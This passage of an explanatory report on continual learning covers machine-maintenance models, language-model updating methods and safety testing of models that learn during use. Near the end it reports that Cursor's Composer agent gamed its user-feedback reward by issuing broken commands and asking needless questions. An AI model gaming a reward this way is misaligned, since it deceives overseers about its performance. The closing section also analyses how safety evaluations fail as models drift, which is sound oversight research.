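and training on the old products gave θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1. Vibration varied widely on those products, with an average squared reading of 1, while temperature hardly varied, with an average squared reading of 0.1. If the noise in the wear measurements has variance 1, these averages are F₁ and F₂. On the new product, both readings are 1 and the true wear is 6, but the old weights predict 3. The new loss is L(θ) = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 6)².

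| Training on the new product | θ₁ | θ₂ | Predicted wear (true value 6) | Added squared error on old products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| No penalty | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.48 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 0.69 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 2.14 | 2.43 | 4.57 | 0.22 |

Without a penalty, both weights change equally, because changing either one fits the new product's data equally well. EWC changes mainly the temperature weight, which matters little for the old products. A large λ better preserves performance on the old products but leaves the model unable to fit the new one.

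The last column assumes that vibration and temperature are uncorrelated on the old products. If they rise together, a change in one weight can add to or cancel the effect of a change in the other, and EWC ignores this because it treats each weight separately. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) also criticizes such penalties for relying on a global estimate of importance instead of measuring what is currently drifting.

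EWC stores two numbers per weight. The original version keeps a separate pair for each earlier product, while online EWC merges them into one pair. For a network with seven million weights, like the tumour detector, one pair per weight takes 56 megabytes, however many years of sensor data the network has trained on.

### Fifteen products on one press

Maschler, Pham and Weyrich (2021), in *Regularization-based Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Discrete Manufacturing*, tested EWC and similar penalties on a hydraulic metal press. Eight pumps supply the press from a shared oil reservoir. When one malfunctions, the others compensate, so the operator notices nothing while the other pumps wear faster. The network had to recognise abnormal pumps from pressure readings taken during the production of 15 different products.

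They compared online EWC with three other penalties. *Synaptic intelligence* works like EWC but estimates each weight's importance during training, so it needs no separate calculation afterwards. *Learning without forgetting*, the LwF of the photograph experiments, keeps the new model's answers close to the old model's. The table gives accuracy after training on five or eight products in turn, averaged over 20 random sequences:

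| Method | Five products, mean | Five products, worst | Eight products, mean | Eight products, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 66% | 52% | 61% | 50% |
| Learning without forgetting | 68% | 57% | 62% | 50% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 68% | 57% | 62% | 54% |
| EWC | 77% | 67% | 73% | 64% |
| Online EWC | 82% | 79% | 75% | 68% |

Online EWC forgot the least but gradually became worse at learning new products. In the longer sequences, its accuracy on the product it was currently learning fell from 90% for the first product to 68% for the eighth. Maschler and colleagues concluded that the penalty's capacity was probably exhausted by then. Bosch's sequence is three times as long, so a penalty alone might not be enough there. The results may also overstate online EWC's advantage, because Maschler and colleagues tuned the basic network using online EWC, which had done best in initial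 tests.

In a set of robot tasks that *Physical AI* describes, however, EWC was worse than ordinary fine-tuning at both retaining earlier skills and learning new ones.

### Rebuilding old data from the model

Replay usually works better than penalties, but it needs old examples. *Replay driven continual learning* (Sen, Goknil and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that stores only selected parts of the old sensor data. ReCL, the method in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), stores no old data and reconstructs examples from the network's weights.

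This is possible because gradient training tends to push a network towards weights that separate the classes by the widest possible margin, and the examples nearest the boundary largely determine those weights. An algorithm can therefore search for artificial inputs that would have produced the network's weights, and mix them with the new product's data. Janetzky and colleagues found large gains when they added ReCL to existing continual learning methods, both on public datasets and on data from precision machining at Bosch.

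ReCL reduces the volume of data that factories must store, but it may not resolve governance restrictions, which Janetzky and colleagues list among the reasons why factories can't keep old data. If the readings can be reconstructed from the model's weights, deleting the files may not satisfy a rule against keeping the data.

### From a prediction to a maintenance decision

A factory needs more than a failure probability to decide when to stop a machine. Feuerriegel combined continual learning with *robust optimisation*, which chooses the action with the lowest cost in the worst case within a plausible range.

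Suppose a planned stop costs €2,000 and a breakdown costs €20,000. Stopping the machine is cheaper on average if its probability of failure exceeds 2,000 / 20,000, or 10%. The model predicts 7% for a machine making a new configuration, but the true figure could be five points higher or lower. The ordinary rule uses the 7% prediction, which gives an expected breakdown cost of €1,400, so the machine keeps running. The robust rule uses the worst case of 12%, which gives €2,400, so the machine is stopped. If the prediction could be off by only two points, as it might be for a familiar configuration, the worst case would be €1,800 and the machine would keep running under both rules.

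When the prediction was right, the caution costs money, here an extra €600 on average. The choice of range matters a great deal, because with ten points either way the rule would stop every machine with a predicted risk above zero.

Robust methods differ in what they treat as uncertain. Wiebe, Cecílio and Misener (2018) allow for uncertain sensor data about wear when they plan production and maintenance together. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) applies an uncertainty range to the model's inputs and takes the final decision into account during training. A small example in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) treats the data distribution as uncertain. Its robust rule gives up some value near the boundary of the safe region but crosses into the unsafe region much less often when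 the test data differ from the training data.

Because missed failures are expensive, costs can fall much faster than the number of errors. At the prices above, a missed failure costs €18,000 more than a planned stop, and an unnecessary stop costs €2,000. A model with 10 missed failures and 20 unnecessary stops therefore wastes €220,000. Halving the missed failures to 5 reduces the waste to €130,000, a 41% drop, but reduces total errors by only 17%. A cost reduction like Bosch's therefore does not imply a similar improvement in accuracy, and *Toward Decision-Oriented Prognostics* (2025) finds that accuracy and good maintenance decisions can conflict.

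### When failures become known

Feuerriegel describes the Bosch problem as one of changing configurations and limited storage, not late labels, but these problems can occur together. If the model predicts whether a machine will fail within 30 days, a breakdown can be labeled immediately, but "no failure" takes 30 days to confirm. A new configuration therefore starts with few reliable labels.

*Analysis of Incremental Learning and Windowing to Handle Combined Dataset Shifts* (Spieß, Reimann and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case of late labels at a truck manufacturer. The company wanted to predict which new trucks would have a powertrain failure so that it could fit them with a stronger part. At the start of 2017, it had data on 80,948 trucks built in the previous two years, of which 97 had failed. Five years later, 7,245 of the same trucks had failed, so the 2017 data contained just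 over 1% of the eventual failures. The classifier trained on that data identified 55.9% of the trucks that later failed, compared with 50% for assigning the part at random.

Using only the 2016 trucks would not have solved the problem. They resembled the new trucks more than the 2015 trucks did (82% similarity against 77%), but only 15 of them had failed by then, compared with 82 of the 2015 trucks.

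Maintenance can also prevent a label from arriving. If staff replace a tool early, they don't learn whether it would have failed, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Robust optimisation makes this worse for new configurations, because it schedules their maintenance earliest. A factory could inspect the parts it removes and record their wear, which gives a partial label without waiting for a breakdown.

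### If Bosch could keep all its data

The Bosch result comes from one company, whose history provides only one real sequence of tasks, so continual learning may rank differently elsewhere. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection in factories, finds that performance depends on both the detector and the structure of the task sequence.

Storage limits affect the result even more. A machine with 20 sensors, each taking 10,000 readings a second at four bytes per reading, would produce about 25 terabytes a year. If the factory makes one part every ten seconds and summarises each part as 200 numbers, a year of summaries takes only 2.5 gigabytes. The team could easily keep the summaries, but without the raw signal it could not extract new features from it later.

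With the summaries, a team could retrain on every configuration whenever a new one arrived. If all 25 had equal amounts of data, this would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 configurations' worth, 13 times as much as training on each new configuration once. That is probably manageable for a small network that retrains every two and a half months. The reason to use continual learning would then be to save computation, and it would probably lose some or all of its lead in accuracy, because training on all the configurations together avoids forgetting.

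A method can store all past data without retraining on it. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, kept a pretrained network fixed and stored 256 numbers for each of CLOC's 39 million photographs, about 40 gigabytes. To classify a new photograph, the method finds the most similar stored ones and takes a vote among their labels. It was over 20% more accurate than methods that updated the network, even when those could keep every past photograph. Labels arrived immediately in that test, so the method could benefit from consecutive photographs being taken in the same place. But the design also suits a factory, because adding a new configuration only means adding its examples to the store, which changes no weights and leaves the old examples intact.

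## Keeping language models current: retraining, continued training and external memory

Labels for training a language model arrive with the text, because the model learns to predict each next word and the text contains that word. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" supplies "The capital of Australia is" as an input and "Canberra" as its label. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A web page therefore provides hundreds of labelled examples as soon as it is published, with no need for annotators.

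Text about recent events arrives late. If a country elects a new prime minister in March, the correct answer to the question of who holds the office changes, which is an example of concept drift. A model whose training text ends in January will keep naming the previous prime minister, and for a while so will most of the text on the web.

Evidence of whether the model's answers were right also comes late, and often never comes. Next-word training teaches a model which words tend to follow others, without checking that the resulting text is true. A user who asks for a program finds out whether it works by running it, and one who asks for medical advice may find out months later, but neither has to tell the company.

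### TiC-LM: ten years of web text, one month at a time

Retraining a large language model from scratch on all text to date is very expensive. *Continued training* updates the existing weights on newer text instead. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *TiC-LM*, using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They divided the text into 114 monthly snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, with 2.9 trillion tokens available for training, and ran more than 150 experiments.

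Most of the models had three billion weights. A continued run trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and divided the rest equally among the other 113 months, which gave each about 2.9 billion when the total was 440 billion. In the replay runs, half of each month's tokens came from that month and half from all earlier ones. The alternative was to retrain from scratch roughly every two years, which took seven models and 1.16 trillion tokens.

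The score is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The table shows each method's log perplexity minus that of a single model trained from scratch on all the months together. A difference of 0.05 means the method's perplexity is about 5% higher, and a negative difference means the method did better.

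| Method | Tokens (billions) | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month | Text from later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training, new text only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| The same, with smaller training steps as the years pass | 440 | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| The same, with replay as well | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

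Models that continued training with replay did as well on old text as the retrained models and better on current and future text, with 2.6 times less computing. Part of their advantage on current text comes from the schedule, since a model retrained every two years is on average a year old.

The saving from continued training depends on how many models a team would otherwise train. The last from-scratch model took 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole continued run, so a team that needed only one model in 2024 would have used fewer tokens by training it from scratch. The seven retrained models averaged about 165 billion tokens each. At that rate, retraining every year would take about 2 trillion tokens, 4.5 times as many as the continued run.

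Replay also helped some subjects and harmed others. The next table gives the same kind of gap for text from the current month:

| Test | New text only | With replay and smaller steps | Retraining every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| Documentation of PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
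| Documentation of NumPy | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Changed facts on Wikipedia | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

A single replay ratio for the whole web cannot suit every subject, so Li and colleagues suggest ratios that adapt. The programming library PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying text from before then leaves less training time for text about it. NumPy, another programming library, came out in 1995, and much of what the web contains about it is in the older snapshots.

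Continued training also fell slightly short on general abilities. Averaged over 22 standard tests, the final from-scratch model scored 50.6%, while the continued runs with 440 billion tokens scored between 48.8% and 50.1%. Some of this gap may come from the starting point rather than from training on the months in order, since a run that started from the May 2013 model and trained on all the other months at once scored only 49.9%.

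A model often did best on a given month's Wikipedia facts years after it trained on that month's snapshot, even without replay. Pages about an event keep appearing long after it, and the web archive may copy a changed Wikipedia page late. The label for a new fact therefore arrives gradually, as more pages repeat it.

The experiments used small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so they don't show what continued training does to a finished chatbot. Li and colleagues also left out the cost of keeping old text, which could matter if a publisher's permission expires.

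### When a trained network learns worse than a new one

The TiC-LM models started from weights that were already useful, but long training can reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) measured this on small image classifiers in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*. They trained a network on 70 classes of images, then added 30 more classes and kept all the old data. Continuing from the existing weights took about as long as training from scratch and ended slightly less accurate, at 65.3% against 65.9%.

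Four changes reversed the result:

- **Shrink and perturb.** Before training continues, each weight becomes 0.4 times its old value plus 0.001 times a random number. A weight of 0.50 becomes about 0.20. The weights keep their relative sizes, and so much of what the network learned, but the network can change more easily.
- **A pull towards the random starting weights.** A penalty discourages the weights from moving far from where the first training run began.
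- **Fewer uninformative examples.** The easiest and hardest tenths of the old pictures appear one tenth as often as the rest, because the network already knows the former and never learns the latter.
- **A shorter schedule.** The training steps shrink to their minimum in a fraction of the usual time.

The shorter schedule alone lowered accuracy, but it reduced computation the most when combined with the other three. In the main result, continued training matched the accuracy of a network trained from scratch while using 2.7 times less computation. With the shortest schedule, it used 5.3 times less computation than an ordinary from-scratch network and 4.3 times less than one that also used the penalty. On four other image collections, a moderately short schedule reduced computation by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1.

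These figures exclude the computation used to train the old model. They also come from small networks and datasets, so the exact ratio will not carry over to language models. For language models too, though, a comparison between retraining and continued training probably depends on how the team restarts the old network.

### Choosing the new text

A developer can also save computing by training on less text. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued training a language model with 1.1 billion weights on medical text and tried to predict beforehand how training on each document would change the weights.

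They used the Fisher information, the measure of each weight's importance in the weight penalties tested on factory data. For each document, the method computes the gradient g, the direction in which training on it would push the weights, and makes two versions:

- a = √F · g, which emphasises the weights that matter most for what the model already knows
- b = g / √F, which emphasises the weights that matter little

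If two weights have F = 4 and F = 0.25 and the gradient is 1 for both, then a = (2, 0.5) and b = (0.5, 2). The method then looks for a set of documents with a high value of

log det(I + β Σ a aᵀ) + α · log det(I + γ Σ b bᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and α, β and γ are settings. The determinant favours documents that push in different directions. With β = 1, two documents whose vectors a have length 1 and point the same way contribute log 3, or 1.10, while two at right angles contribute log 4, or 1.39.

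Zhao and colleagues reward documents that push on important weights because they regard them as exercising existing knowledge, and the experiments support keeping these documents. Without the first term, the loss on general tests rose from 0.4 to 5.0 percentage points. Without the second, the gain on medical questions fell from 5.5 points to 0.8.

Their main comparison was with ordinary replay, which mixed 30% general text into the medical text:

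| | Replay, 10 billion tokens | Selected text, 1 billion | Selected text, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, including selection | 271.4 | 69.3 | 184.0 |
| Operations (10¹⁸) | 62.1 | 10.9 | 35.5 |
| Change on medical questions (points) | −2.0 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Loss on general tests (points) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Training on a tenth of the tokens reduced GPU-hours by a factor of 3.9, not ten, because the method computes gradients for many documents that it then rejects. Replay is also a weak baseline in this test, as it left the model worse at medicine than before. Selection takes 71% more GPU-hours than training on 4 billion tokens of randomly chosen medical text, which would take about 108. The extra computation improves accuracy, since random text raised the medical score by only 0.2 points and lowered the general one by 3.5. The experiment covered a new subject rather than newer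 text, so it doesn't show whether the method would pick out recent facts.

### Adding weights instead of changing them

A team can avoid overwriting old knowledge by freezing the existing weights and training only new ones. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + B·A and trains only A and B, two much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If A and B have a thickness, or rank, of 16, they contain 131,072 weights in total, less than 1% as many.

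Removing such an adapter restores the old model exactly. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter trained on one subject after another can also forget the earlier subjects, and keeping a separate adapter for each subject requires choosing the right one for each question.

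*TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) describes added parameters meant to remove this choice. The system uses the same network for every input, stores no old text and receives no subject labels. The main test trained models on a billion tokens each of prose, Python code, mathematics, biomedical text, Chinese and JavaScript, in that order. When training started from a pretrained GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on earlier subjects ended about 54% higher with ordinary fine-tuning, 39% higher with a LoRA adapter and 14% higher with TFGN. After the Python phase, a larger model trained with ordinary fine-tuning continued a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence with Python code.

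These results warrant caution, partly because Ganguli works alone and does not disclose how the mechanism works, so other researchers cannot reproduce them. TFGN also roughly doubles the size of GPT-2 Medium, from about 355 million weights to 739 million, giving it more capacity than the methods it is compared with. It may forget less partly because it learns less. Its largest drop in perplexity on a newly trained subject was 49%, compared with 75% for ordinary fine-tuning. The best figure, a rise of only 0.7%, comes from the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, which was trained on only three of the six subjects.

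According to Transformer, Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that learns while the model is in use. The module changes its own weights when something unexpected appears in the text, and the main network stays frozen.

### Changing what the model reads

*Retrieval-augmented generation* does not change the model's weights. The operator keeps a searchable collection of documents. For each question, the system finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. A new prime minister's name becomes available as soon as someone adds a page that contains it. The operator can correct a mistake by deleting the page that contains it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a single fact from a network's weights.

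Stored notes work in a similar way, except that the model writes them. After a task, it records what it learned, such as a customer's preferred format, and reads the record before the next task. Notes suit lessons from a single workplace, which are usually too few to train on. They also remain usable when a new model replaces the old one, whereas updates to the old model's weights are lost.

Reading retrieved text, however, takes computing for every question. A service that answers a million questions a day and reads 5,000 retrieved tokens for each would read 5 billion tokens a day, more than a continued TiC-LM run trained on in a month. Reading a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so with a model of the same size, the service would use more computing on reading within two days than that month's training took. Storing a fact in the weights may therefore take less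 computing if nearly every user needs it, while looking it up takes less if only one user does.

The space for notes is also limited. A model that reserves half of a million-token context window for notes would fill that half in 250 days if it added 2,000 tokens a day. It can shorten its notes or move details into searchable files, but it then has to predict which details will matter later. Ganguli argues that large collections of company documents will not fit into any planned context window. Search avoids that limit for individual facts, but it is less clear that it helps with a skill that no single passage explains.

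### New domains and changing facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares stored instructions with weight updates by testing eight update methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Two of the methods change only the text given to the model. GEPA rewrites the instructions, and ACE maintains a written playbook. Among the methods that change all the weights, SDFT trains the model while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version, and GRPO uses reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

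The methods ranked differently for each kind of change:

- **New domains.** The model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40% and lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above its starting level on all three.
- **Changed facts.** The model learned facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and the test also covered facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its F1 score on them was still only 0.24, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts halved, from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved moderately on the new facts and kept the old ones.
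- **Weak, noisy signals.** The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether the share price would rise in the next 30 days. SDFT reached an accuracy of about 62% on later years, up from roughly 50%. GRPO got worse, because a share price often rewards a bad argument.
- **Tasks that depend on earlier steps.** The model worked through chains of actions in an imitation of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, the ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model from 32% to 47%. Fine-tuning the small model on a stronger one's successful attempts raised it from zero to 40%.

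Keeping the updated model close to the previous one helped when the old answers were still right but did harm when some of them had changed, and replay has the same weakness.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that methods based on instructions alone are insufficient in most of its settings. The experiments left out retrieval, so this conclusion does not extend to it. A system that could search the newest Wikipedia copy would probably find most of the changed facts without learning them. The model was small and ran without its step-by-step reasoning mode, and a stronger model may write and use notes better. The financial and biology results are better evidence for changing weights, because they test a way of working rather than a list of facts.

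### Updates from users' reactions

A few companies already update a model's weights several times a day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer's choice to accept or ignore each suggestion is used in place of a label. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and this feedback arrives within seconds.

Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning, which makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The method works best with data on how users react to the current version, so Cursor has to release each version before it can collect data for the next training step. In September 2025, Cursor reported that one such cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

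The company extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course, the company announced this in March 2026 and can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for lost abilities. The reward depends on signs such as whether the user kept an edit or sent an annoyed reply. Users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, according to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers.

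These signals arrive quickly because they measure users' reactions instead of correctness. A programmer may keep an edit whose bug appears a month later, and the reward will not change. Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by sometimes issuing broken commands. It also asked unnecessary questions instead of editing, because users could not react badly to an edit it never made. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

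Feedback on Composer now arrives within an hour, but Cursor expects it to slow down as agents take on longer tasks and users check in every few hours or less often. Feedback on a whole task will be clearer than feedback on a single edit. However, if a task takes eight hours and a new version ships every five, the company will have already replaced the model by the time the feedback arrives.

Quick updates from users also build on slower ones. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 by continuing to train Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model, on a large collection of code, and then applying reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own software.

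### Do models need to learn all the time?

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, think that learning should never stop. Their "big world hypothesis", which they present in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, holds that the world is far more complex than any model of it, so every model is an approximation that needs constant correction. On this view, a frozen model with good notes will always miss things that nobody thought to write down.

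Sutton also calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind *continual backpropagation*, an algorithm that resets a few little-used units of a network to random values as it trains. Verwimp and colleagues use a simplified version, a penalty that pulls weights towards their starting values, and their results support the claim that a network can regain its ability to learn. Keeping old knowledge is a separate problem, and their experiments don't show that the penalty solves it, because the network could still train on all the old pictures.

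Others expect less radical methods to be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that larger systems will end up indistinguishable from human learners without a special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models would transform the world even without continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, was more sceptical, telling the publication Transformer that models still depend on people to prepare their training data, and that a real learner would have to gather its own and work out which problem it is solving.

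Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as a solution. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey from August, classifies methods by when a system learns, where it stores what it learns and what drives the update, so updating written notes counts as learning, just as updating weights does. By that definition, systems that learn from use are already deployed, and Cursor's models even change their weights. It is harder to build a single model that absorbs new facts and skills as it works without losing old ones. None of the eight methods tested on Qwen3-8B handled every kind of change, although a test of one small open model is weak evidence about the leading laboratories' unpublished work.

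### Testing a model that keeps changing

Safety testers usually examine a finished model and assume that users will get the same one. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains how learning during use undermines this assumption. For example, suppose a coding assistant refuses to write an attack program, and some users reply that they are security professionals. Many of them are telling the truth and are happier when the assistant helps, so a model that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Further training can also accidentally overwrite the training that makes a model refuse, because both change the same weights.

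Cursor avoids part of the problem by freezing and testing each version before release. Outside testers are slower, and at one version every five hours, a two-week evaluation would finish about 67 versions late. Its result would be out of date, just as a late label is.

Small changes can also add up between tests. Suppose a company releases an update whenever the share of harmful requests that the model refuses has fallen by at most 0.2 percentage points since the previous version. Over 33 updates in a week, the share could fall by 6.6 points without any version failing. Comparing each version with the one that the outside testers examined would catch this. The Oxford researchers propose limiting drift from the tested version and re-evaluating any model that exceeds the limit. They also propose keeping detailed logs of what the model learned and separating the parts that may change from the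 parts that hold safety behaviour. They note that none of these measures is fully developed.

Test results can become outdated even when a model's weights are frozen. GEPA changed only Qwen3-8B's instructions, yet the model became worse at facts that had not changed. An assistant that writes its own notes can drift in the same way, so testers should evaluate the model and its notes together. Because the notes are text, a person can read them, compare them with an earlier copy and delete them.
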